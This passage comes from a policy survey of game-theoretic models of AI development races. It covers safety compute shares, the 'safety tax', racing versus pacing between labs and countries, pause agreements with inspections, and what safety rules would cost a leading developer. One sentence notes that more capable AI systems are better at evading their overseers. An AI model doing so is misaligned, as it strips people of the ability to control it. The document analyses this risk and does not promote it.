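In the last row, nearly tripling the safety share has almost no effect. Someone who doubts that safety research works could take this as a reason to skip it, but it gives little reason to hurry, because full speed then leads to catastrophe almost every time. To favour full speed on these grounds, they would also have to think that AI models are not very dangerous.

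Another assumption is that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because an AI that surpasses every expert and is still under control can help control its successors. If the final AI model stays as dangerous as it was on the last day of that period, except for any reduction from later safety research, the risk is above 99 percent with or without the larger safety share.

Safety work that also advances capability causes a different problem. Some of the chips the regulator moves to safety research go on speeding up development, so it can't tell in advance how large the downside of such work will be. Gan finds that not knowing about this effect can leave the risk almost 6 points higher than it needs to be. Not knowing how productive safety research is adds almost no risk by comparison, because nearly the same constant shares of compute, among those he tests, come out best either way.

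The AI Futures Project proposes a way around the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research. It suggests that a company devote 25 percent of its compute to safety research whose code and results it must publish, with limited exceptions, and at least 70 percent to outside customers. A company that used the published quarter for capability research would supply all the compute but share the benefit with all its competitors. However, safety researchers might avoid experiments on the company's best models for fear of revealing its methods, and those experiments may matter most. The project would therefore start with about 5 percent and let auditors approve exceptions.

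### Compute prices and the safety tax

In the models so far, the developer has a fixed stock of chips. If it has to buy them, scarcity raises their price, which affects how much safety research it does. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* whether more expensive compute makes AI safer or more dangerous. In their model, several developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms everyone.

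Each developer's results depend on how it uses its compute:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

"Safety" here means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so a value of 4 is odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how strongly each kind of work responds to compute, while *A* and *B* measure how good the developer is at it. The key quantity, θ, measures the safety tax, or how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If θ is zero, a stronger system is no harder to make safe, and if θ is negative, it is easier.

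For identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is less than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that α/β is 1. Compute then becomes cheap enough for every developer to buy four times as much, and each divides it between safety and performance in the same proportions as before. Performance doubles. The extra compute for safety would double the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides those odds by 2^θ.

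| Safety tax, θ | Chance of avoiding disaster before | Chance with four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 85% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 74% |

Cheap chips improve safety in the first row, so a tax on them would do harm. In the last row, they let performance grow faster than safety, and a shortage protects everyone a little. People who argue about whether scarcity is dangerous are therefore partly arguing about θ, which nobody has measured for the systems they worry about.

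Training on human feedback suggests a low value of θ, because it made models both better behaved and more useful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes how the market can reward such work. Businesses that build products on a model bear some of the cost when it misbehaves, so they will pay the developer more for a safer one, and competition among those businesses generally increases the developer's investment in safety. This works for failures that customers notice and that cost them money. Developers have much less market incentive to prevent a loss of control, which has never happened. θ is most likely to be high for that kind of failure, because a more capable system is better at evading its overseers.

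The condition on θ also assumes that the price changes for everyone. Export controls make compute more expensive for one side only, which is closer to another case that Jensen and colleagues consider, a subsidy for a single developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely unless θ is low, because the favoured developer uses its cheaper chips to improve performance while its rivals are still close enough to compete.

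Helping the more careful developer can also be a mistake. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the other does, it is better to subsidize the one that expects it to be hard. When their beliefs are closer, the same subsidy often reduces safety, because it can push the less careful developer to cut more corners to keep up.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they computed the developers' best choices for many combinations of values. They accepted a claim if it held in every combination they tried, so exceptions are possible. The result about very large subsidies also assumes the prize is the same size however good the winner's AI is. If more powerful AI is worth more to its owner, a developer with no serious rivals still has a reason to use its chips to improve performance.

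## Models of rivals who share the risk of disaster

Without a regulator like the one in Gan's single-developer model, developers decide for themselves how to divide their compute, and each one's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Two rivals can then both race even though each would prefer that neither did. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps work out when this happens.

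### Why both sides race

In the earlier example, two equal developers compete for a prize worth 100. Racing raises the risk of disaster from 5 percent to 30 percent, so each can expect 47.5 if both are careful and 35 if both race.

If only one of them races, it wins 80 percent of the time, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 × 100, or 64, while its careful rival's is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100, or 16.

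Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 64 instead of 47.5 against a careful rival, and 35 instead of 16 against a racing one. So both race, and each ends up 12.5 worse off than if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More information about the danger wouldn't help, because both developers could know every number in the example and still race.

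Suppose instead that racing is more dangerous, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent if one developer races and 70 percent if both do. The table shows what one developer can expect in each version.

| Its own choice | Rival careful, lower risk | Rival races, lower risk | Rival careful, higher risk | Rival races, higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47.5 | 16 | 47.5 | 10 |
| Race | 64 | 35 | 40 | 15 |

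At the higher risk, a developer with a careful rival gets more by being careful too, so mutual caution is now stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a developer that expects its rival to race gets 15 by racing and only 10 by being careful. This is a coordination game, and its outcome depends on whether the developers trust each other to be careful. With these numbers, a developer should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival will be.

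The first game turns into the second when the risk of disaster with one racer exceeds about 41 percent. If the risk with two racers rose above 80 percent while the risk with one stayed at 50 percent, each developer would do better to be careful even if its rival raced.

There are three possibilities: rivals always race, they may settle on either course, or they always hold back. Most of the models below share this pattern but differ in what moves a contest from one possibility to another.

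### Cutting corners and knowing the rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first mathematical model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, so a safety level of 0.6 means a 40 percent risk of disaster.

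When μ is large, skill mostly decides who wins, but when it is small, a team can overtake more skilled rivals by skimping on safety. The teams also feel some *enmity* toward each other, measured by a number *e* between 0 and 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The danger also depends on whether the teams know nobody's skill (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for four cases.

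| Teams | Enmity, *e* | Range of skill, μ | Risk if nobody's skill is known | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone's is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In these cases, the danger rises with the number of teams and falls as enmity between them falls. However, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and extra teams make them less likely to win.

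Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's skill, including their own. A leader that knows everyone's skill can see how close the second team is, and it has to cut its safety far enough to stay in front. If *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether the race is close, so it has less reason to cut safety. Knowing everyone's skill is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own, as the last row shows.

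This is a reason to worry about AI companies that follow one another's test scores closely, but it isn't a good argument for secrecy in general. Each team in the model chooses once and can't react to what the others do, and the information is about how capable the teams are. Information about whether a rival is keeping a promise could have the opposite effect.

### Whether a bigger disaster deters

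RAND's model is closest to the payoff example. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, call it mathematically neutral because it takes no position on how large the danger is. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still reaches AGI first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

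Each country accelerates whatever the other does if:

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the extra chance of coming first times how much more first place is worth than second. With a prize of 100, nothing for second place and an *x* of 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 100, or 30. A shared cost below 30 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a higher one gives a coordination game. If second place were worth 40, the threshold would fall to 0.3 × 60, or 18. So diplomats can make restraint easier by convincing both governments that the danger is greater or by making second place less bad.

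Mutual acceleration stays stable in this model however large *c* is. Because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, a country avoids nothing by holding back once its rival has accelerated. That assumption favours racing, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result would change if a second racer added to the danger.

They also let the countries choose again in every round until someone builds AGI, and collect some benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each can then threaten to accelerate for good if the other does so once. If AGI is likely to be many rounds away, the threat works as long as the countries benefit more in the meantime when both are careful than when both race. It stops working if AGI is so close that accelerating once might be enough to win. The threat also requires some form of inspection, so that each country can see what the other is doing.

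Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan, a finance scholar, studies a race that is already under way and compares being the first to deploy AGI with being second. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* the damage that a disaster does to each side, and π the chance that the system is safe. If the second side gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

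first = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second = −(1 − π)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares them. In this model, deploying is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, regardless of the size of the disaster.

Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 200 and the chance of disaster is 30 percent. A side will deploy once *V* passes about 14, although it can't expect to come out ahead until *V* passes 100. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region. If *D* doubles to 400, the side still deploys once *V* passes about 14, but it can't expect to come out ahead until *V* passes about 186.

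At a *V* of 50, the side that deploys expects to lose 35 and the other expects to lose 60. If neither deployed, both would lose nothing. Tan's result depends on leaving that option out, because the damage cancels only if somebody is going to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the RAND model describes choices before a race begins, whereas here the opponent's acceleration is already the default. That may fairly describe the last weeks of a race between two sides that can't communicate. It is less convincing for a race with years left, because a side that holds back may lower the risk of disaster, as it does in the payoff example.

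The model also shows how a sincere concern for safety can make things worse. If a developer thinks its own system has a 75 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70, it believes that deploying first lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. With a *D* of 200, that is worth 10, enough to cover the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The more it fears a disaster, the stronger this motive becomes. The slightly safer builder in Carlsmith's example had the same motive. If both rivals believe they are the safer builder, at least one of them must be wrong.

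Tan considers two remedies:

- **Liability.** Anyone who deployed an uncertified system would forfeit money deposited beforehand, since nobody could collect damages after a global catastrophe. Closing the region this way would take a deposit of twice *D*, which Tan concedes no company or government could pay for a disaster on that scale. A smaller deposit would still help.
- **Sharing the prize.** In the example, the second side would need about 46 percent of the value for deployment to wait until it benefited both sides together.

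Tan expects that even a serious but survivable accident would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when self-interest alone would lead a government to stop developing superintelligence. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. In their model, a country that races accepts a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, and a country that pauses causes no disaster. They count a safe victory as 1 and a disaster as −*C*. If the winner takes everything, a rival's safe victory counts as 0.

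The formulas give different results for evenly matched rivals than for a race with a clear leader. The table assumes that a small advantage in capability matters a good deal. The clear leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries chose the same course.

| Rivals | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: either both race or both pause | *C* above 8.9 |
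| Clear leader | *C* below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | *C* above 3.6 |

On Carlsmith's scale, where extinction is worth 0 and a country's own victory is worth 1, a *C* of 1.6 means the country values its rival's victory at about 0.61. A mutual pause between evenly matched rivals can therefore last only if each thinks the other's victory would be at least 61 percent as good as its own. For a pause to be the only stable outcome, the figure would have to be about 90 percent. A government that expects permanent tyranny if its rival wins values that victory far below both thresholds.

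The second row shows that a leader can't count on others to follow its example. The leader can pause, but doing so gives the follower its best chance in the race, and the follower will take it until disaster looks considerably worse.

Uncertainty about who would win makes restraint easier. If a given advantage in capability counts for half as much, the level at which two equal rivals both pause falls from 8.9 to about 2.2. Speed is then less likely to bring victory, while the risk of disaster from racing stays the same. Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain, which agrees with the RAND formula.

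In this model, a country that "pauses" can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely. The formulas therefore describe a choice between fast, risky development and slower, perfectly safe development. A real moratorium would keep both sides from winning while it lasted, and slower development would in practice still carry some risk.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because open letters, polls and new government institutes show growing fear of uncontrolled AI. That is weak evidence about *C*, which compares disaster with defeat, because a government can grow more afraid of both at once.

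### Rivals that can watch and respond

In most of these models, rivals choose once. Real companies see each other's releases and can change speed at any time, so they can threaten or reward each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can respond to each other this way. Each chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety improves at a fixed speed *g*, between those limits, which neither company controls. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the level safety has reached. If it goes above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits.

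A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The danger of racing is λ, a constant rate over time.

| Danger | What the companies can settle on |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the companies get when both race instead of keeping to the speed of safety. If the danger is below this limit, the two companies jointly gain by racing. The upper limit is larger because it excludes the harm from a rival's progress. If the danger is above the upper limit, a company does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

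With α at 2, β at 1 and safety improving at half of full speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety improves at nine tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support pacing. Better safety research narrows the gap between the safe speed and full speed, so companies have less to gain by abandoning pacing. This benefit couldn't appear in the single-developer model.

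In the pacing outcome, the leader gives up its lead by waiting while the follower races to catch up, because both will then advance only as fast as safety does. If the follower intends to keep racing, slowing down is a mistake, though sometimes a small one. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. When safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to race forever.

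The two companies can also sustain pacing by threatening, as in RAND's repeated game, to race permanently if either one stops pacing. As long as the danger stays below the upper limit, this threat works if and only if both companies prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing.

Secrecy weakens the threat. If companies use new models internally before releasing them, a rival learns of an advance only at release. A cheater can then build a lead before anyone responds, and it keeps that lead during the race that follows. In the middle range of danger, pacing can fail if the delay before release is too long. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators follow their internal progress.

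This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals increased the danger. The results differ because the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Companies that can respond later can use it to catch a cheater, which gives each of them a reason not to cheat. AI development is a long series of choices, so the newer result is the better guide until the race is nearly over, when no rounds remain in which to punish cheating.

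### Three laboratories and a common rule

The models above don't estimate how much time or risk is at stake. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates both by putting three competing laboratories into the takeoff model described earlier, in which going at full speed carries a 75 percent risk. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

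A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the future profits of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one laboratory wins a prize worth half of the industry's total value. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

| Situation | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
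|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the harm that its own research does | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| A head start doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets the share that maximizes the three laboratories' combined profits, without counting anyone else's losses. So even owners who cared only about money would want to take almost four times as long, if their rivals had to do the same. If the rule also required a 25 percent safety share, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent.

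Two forces push the laboratories away from that outcome. First, each laboratory's speed endangers the profits of all three, but each laboratory considers only its own profits. Second, the laboratories are competing for a prize. A head start takes the prize from someone else, so it is worth a lot to one laboratory but nothing to the three together.

These forces can be measured by how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. Under the common rule, waiting a month is worthwhile if it lowers *H*, the total danger over the takeoff period, by 0.0025, which makes up for receiving the profits a month later. A laboratory that decides alone requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much, because the harm it ignores adds 0.005 to the threshold and the contest adds 0.075.

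The extra risk comes from the contest and from each laboratory's failure to count all the harm its own research does. These two causes multiply each other, so the share attributed to the contest depends on which is removed first. If the head start stops mattering first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the possible improvement. If each laboratory first counts all the harm its research does, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then provides only 39 percent of the possible improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

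One laboratory acting alone achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule does. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the other two slow down only from 50 percent to 35, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. That reduction would still be an enormous benefit if the starting figures were right. But the careful laboratory would almost certainly lose the prize, and in the model it has no reason to make that sacrifice.

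Having every laboratory publish its capability findings immediately would work as well as the common rule. None could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also speed up all the others and add to the danger everywhere, so each would weigh all of that danger against its own gain. The laboratories would then choose the slow pace without being forced to.

Real publication falls well short of this. Companies can delay a release, keep their best methods private, or publish to domestic and foreign rivals alike. The leaks that Arbel and Tokson describe partly do the same thing, since a head start is worth less if rivals soon learn how the leader got it. A company that keeps its methods more secret for security therefore also makes winning more valuable.

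The model suggests limited benefits from the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which covers safety controls but doesn't limit speed. If the accord led every company to raise its safety share to 25 percent, racing laboratories would put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. If audits made safety research more productive instead, the laboratories would offset 26 to 34 percent of the benefit by going faster. Both changes would still reduce the risk, and the model leaves out the direct effect of audits, such as finding a dangerous AI system before its release.

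### A pause between countries

A rule that applies to all American companies doesn't bind China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries, using two figures from the AI Futures Project. The follower is six months behind the leader but would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped. At the start, copying the leader accounts for about 81 percent of the follower's progress. A leader therefore has more room for caution than its lead in months suggests.

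If the follower keeps racing, a rule that slows the leader only when the danger becomes high can raise the risk for the whole world, because the follower catches up at a dangerous stage and two countries then have very capable AI instead of one. This counts against the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late, unless the follower slows down too.

Both countries could gain from pausing together, but each would also be tempted to advance in secret. Inspections can discourage this if they detect it early enough for the other country to respond, and they are worth having as long as they cost less than each country gains from the pause. Racing by both countries also remains a stable outcome.

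Such an agreement weakens as compute grows. Both countries freeze their models but keep building data centres, so a secret project would need less and less time to succeed. In Gan's example, the follower could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause but in less than 6 after two years. Inspections would have to become stricter and more expensive every month, and after about 19 months they would cost more than the pause was worth.

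| Terms of the agreement | How long both sides have a reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 18.9 months |
| Both also do a matching amount of safety research, with inspections | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

The AI Futures Project's own proposal for an agreement between the United States and China includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these. A limit on new chips would address the cause directly, because the time needed to cheat shrinks only while compute grows.

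Export controls can make it safer for the leader to agree to a pause, because they preserve its compute advantage. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The model relies on assumed values for each country, so it can't show whether the follower would sign an agreement that fixed its disadvantage in place.

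### What makes racing rational

The models disagree less than their authors' conclusions suggest. Each author describes a different contest.

| Model | Racing is rational when | Restraint can last when |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Cutting corners wins races, and rivals are hostile | Skill decides the winner, and nobody knows who is ahead |
| Abraham and colleagues | The gain from speed exceeds the shared cost | The cost is higher, and each side can check on the other |
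| Tan | Someone will deploy anyway, and second place is worthless | The sides share the prize, or a careless winner pays extra |
| Roussel and colleagues | Defeat is nearly as bad as disaster | Disaster is much worse than defeat for both sides |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The danger is small compared with the profits from speed | The danger is greater, and rivals soon see each other's advances |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Each laboratory decides alone, and a head start helps to win the prize | One rule binds everyone, or all findings are public |
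| Gan | A secret advance would succeed before the other side could respond | Monitoring costs less than each side gains |

Under almost any of these models, someone who expects the winner to take everything and a rival to deploy soon regardless should race, unless the dangers are of the most extreme kind. Someone who thinks second place is tolerable and that rivals can see and respond to each other's moves should seek an agreement.

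Precise figures such as 69 months come from calibration, which means choosing a model's unknown numbers so that it reproduces some target. For the three laboratories, Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research and then calculated how valuable a head start must be to make them do so. Because Gan assumed the half share, the result can't also be evidence that competition drives real companies to it.

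Laboratories may also race for reasons other than fear of rivals. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the laboratories in the model would put more than half their compute into capability research even with no prize for arriving early, because they are impatient for profits and indifferent to one another's losses. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers mentioned earlier are below 12 percent, though they are not specifically for a takeoff at full speed. An executive who believed such a figure might race without fearing rivals, and a policy that only weakened the competition would change little.

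The results are also very sensitive to small changes in the contest. If a head start is half as valuable, three racing laboratories put only 8 percent of their compute into capability research, and the risk falls to 49 percent. If it is twice as valuable, they put in 95 percent, and the risk rises to 81 percent. Going from three laboratories to two has nearly the same effect as halving the value of a head start, and going to four has the same effect as doubling it. Nobody has measured that value, and an error of a factor of two would change the modeled race from desperate to moderate.

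The 69-month figure assumes that compute doubles every six months, which may not happen. At that rate, compute would grow almost 2,900-fold over the period, and 0.06 percent of it would be more than a laboratory's entire starting stock. If chip production slowed, such a small share would take far longer to finish the research, and the best common rule would probably allow more research. The laboratories' payoffs also leave out what customers pay in the meantime, although the common rule devotes nearly all compute to serving them.

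When both racing and restraint are stable, even a well-calibrated model cannot predict which one rivals will choose, because the choice depends on what they believe about each other. The value of a head start is easier to study, because companies already release AI models months apart and researchers can see whether customers stay or leave.

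## Estimates of what caution would cost the leader

A leading developer can lose a few days of its lead or a year of progress to caution, depending on what it gives up. The safety tests that companies run before a release slow them the least, and a cap that would take away most of their research chips would slow them the most. Nearly all the estimates come from people who want developers to be more careful, so their arithmetic is worth redoing.

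### Tests, reports and audits

In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated what safety laws would cost the United States, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, which have similar requirements. The largest AI companies would have to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, test whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, report bad results to the government, and not punish whistleblowers.

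Alexander first estimates the cost of the tests. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, run similar tests on public models, and he guesses their budgets are $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he rounds the total up to $25 million. He expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

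People at AI laboratories told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which campaigners are likely to request next. If the United States could otherwise train a model 10 times as large as China's best, these costs would reduce that to 10/1.02, or about 9.8, times as large.

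A 2 percent loss shortens the lead by about three days, based on the earlier formula for turning a compute ratio into a lead and the same illustrative growth rates.

Alexander's estimate of the cost of a training run looks much too high. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute of every kind in 2026, and final training runs account for only a small part of developers' research spending. If a run costs $2 billion, the same $25 million of tests would add more than 1 percent to its cost. But a company can move money between projects, so it is better to compare the tests with its whole compute budget. They would still be cheap by that measure, at 0.05 percent of OpenAI's $50 billion.

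The 1 percent that laboratory staff suggested is less reliable, because it is an informal guess that combines money with time. Of the two, the loss of time is more likely to exceed 1 percent. Suppose a company develops a new model every six months and spends two weeks testing each one. If all research stopped during the tests, the company would lose about 8 percent of its research time. Staff can continue their research with the previous model, but they go without the new model's help for those two weeks.

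Alexander also considers the case where his cost estimate is too low by a factor of ten and ten such rules are in force. Each rule would then add 10 percent to the cost of training, and together they would double it, cutting a 10-to-1 advantage to 5 to 1. By the same formula, that would take more than three months off the lead, which Dan Wang put at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency. The rules proposed in 2025 would cost too little to affect the race, but many more expensive ones could affect it a great deal.

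Export policy makes a bigger difference. Alexander cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which projected how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Nvidia could also sell China advanced chips, only about twice as much. If the ratio fell from 10 to about 2 and stayed there, the US lead would shrink by almost eight months. Alexander notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules want to allow these sales.

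Some safety rules may lengthen the American lead. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect their models' weights, and good protection stops Chinese spies as well as hostile AI systems. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander worries more about laws that burden users, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether the AI systems they use to make decisions discriminate. He thinks China's best chance is to put slightly worse AI to wider use, and estimates based on the price of a training run leave out the effect of discouraging users.

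### Compute as a reserve

Tests barely slow research, but pacing slows it deliberately. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack, of the research organization Forethought, assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would endanger American national security. Parrack concludes that it would not. The American lead in research is only a few months, but the advantage in compute is about 9 to 1, which Parrack counts as a lead of several years.

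The advantage of any one laboratory is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, presumably because more laboratories share the American total. Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, so Parrack converts 3.5 times the compute into about 1.9 times the speed. Gan's model, which uses a research elasticity of 0.5, gives almost the same answer, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87.

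The leader can use this edge to go faster, or give up some of that speed and use the chips for safety and security. The table applies the same elasticity to two equally advanced laboratories.

| American laboratory's research compute, relative to its rival's | Research speed, relative to its rival's | Share of the American laboratory's research compute left for safety and security |
|---|---|---|
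| 3.5 times | 1.9 times | None |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 43% |
| Equal | Equal | 71% |

On these numbers, an American laboratory could devote 43 percent of its research compute to safety and security and still pull ahead. That is seven times the share that Anthropic reported for safety research in July 2026. The last row doesn't depend on the elasticity, because two equally advanced laboratories with the same chips should progress at about the same speed however strongly research responds to compute.

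The calculation applies only once the two laboratories are level. A laboratory that is behind can copy the leader, so it advances faster than it would through its own research alone. If the American laboratory cut its research to Chinese levels while it was still ahead, its lead would shrink. Parrack accepts this, because the plan is to give up some of the lead for safety and then use the compute advantage to avoid falling behind. But a country that follows this plan may end up with almost no lead, which is the situation Anthropic warns against.

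Parrack thinks this would be tolerable, partly because a lead of a few months isn't secure anyway. China could remove much of it overnight by stealing a model's weights, and Parrack cites 2024 RAND research to argue that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government. Slower research would give them time to improve their security.

Second, a country with nine times the chips can run about nine times as many AI workers, even if its models are no better. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, with plenty left for the economy. The ratio could be even higher if both countries use the same amount of compute for research. If China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research, it has 0.5 left. If the United States has 9 units and its laboratories together also use 0.5 for research, it has 8.5 left, 17 times as much.

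### Three ways the reserve could fail

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

The 3.5-to-1 figure depends heavily on Chinese companies not pooling their compute. At the end of 2025 the world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running. If other countries had a tenth of them and the United States and China split the rest 9 to 1, China had about 1.4 million, while OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million. A single Chinese project using every chip in the country would therefore have had almost as much compute as the largest American laboratory. Parrack writes that if China put half its compute into research, each American laboratory could match it with a small fraction of its own. That is true if several Chinese companies divide the research compute among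 them. If they pooled it, matching it would take about 40 percent of OpenAI's compute and 60 percent of Anthropic's.

Pooling would set China back badly, because it would take chips away from companies that serve customers and from everyone else who uses AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the United States has more than six times China's total compute capacity, and notes that even American companies used only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models. A country with far less compute can therefore still train a few very good models, but in RAND's view it can't deploy AI as widely, try as many approaches or sell as much abroad. Pooling would make these disadvantages worse. The five leading American laboratories together also had about four times China's total compute, so the United States would keep a large advantage if they shared their research, though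 competitors don't normally do that.

If export controls fail, the reserve disappears quickly. At a national ratio of 9 to 1, the American laboratory has 3.5 times its rival's compute. If both ratios fall proportionally, the laboratory loses its compute advantage when the national ratio reaches about 2.6 to 1. The world's total capacity more than triples each year, so new chips soon outnumber old ones. If the United States added only twice as many new chips as China, as in the projection that Alexander cites, the national ratio would fall to about 2.8 to 1 in one year.

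China couldn't do this with its own chips. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to come in 2027 and 2028, when SMIC, China's main manufacturer of advanced chips, will still be catching up. SMIC's process wastes more chips than TSMC's and produces slower ones, and SMIC can't buy the Dutch lithography machines that TSMC uses. The danger therefore comes from smuggling, rentals and American policy, and it exists whether or not American laboratories slow down. But a country that has used up its lead has only its advantage in chips left, so it should make sure that export controls work before it slows down.

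If the leader accidentally lost its lead early on, it could easily regain it. If a Chinese laboratory got three months ahead, an American one that returned all its chips to research and progressed 1.9 times as fast as its rival would catch up in a little over three months, or sooner if it could copy the rival's work.

Catching up may be impossible later, because better models speed up their owner's research. In Gan's model, AI's contribution to research grows tenfold over the takeoff period. If it grows at a steady percentage rate, a rival that is ahead by a little over a quarter of the total progress has models that contribute 1.9 times as much, and the American laboratory's compute advantage is no longer enough for it to catch up. Near the end of the period, a developer at full speed makes that much progress in less than two months. Pacing is therefore safest while AI still contributes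 little to research. After that, the leader needs good information about its rival's progress.
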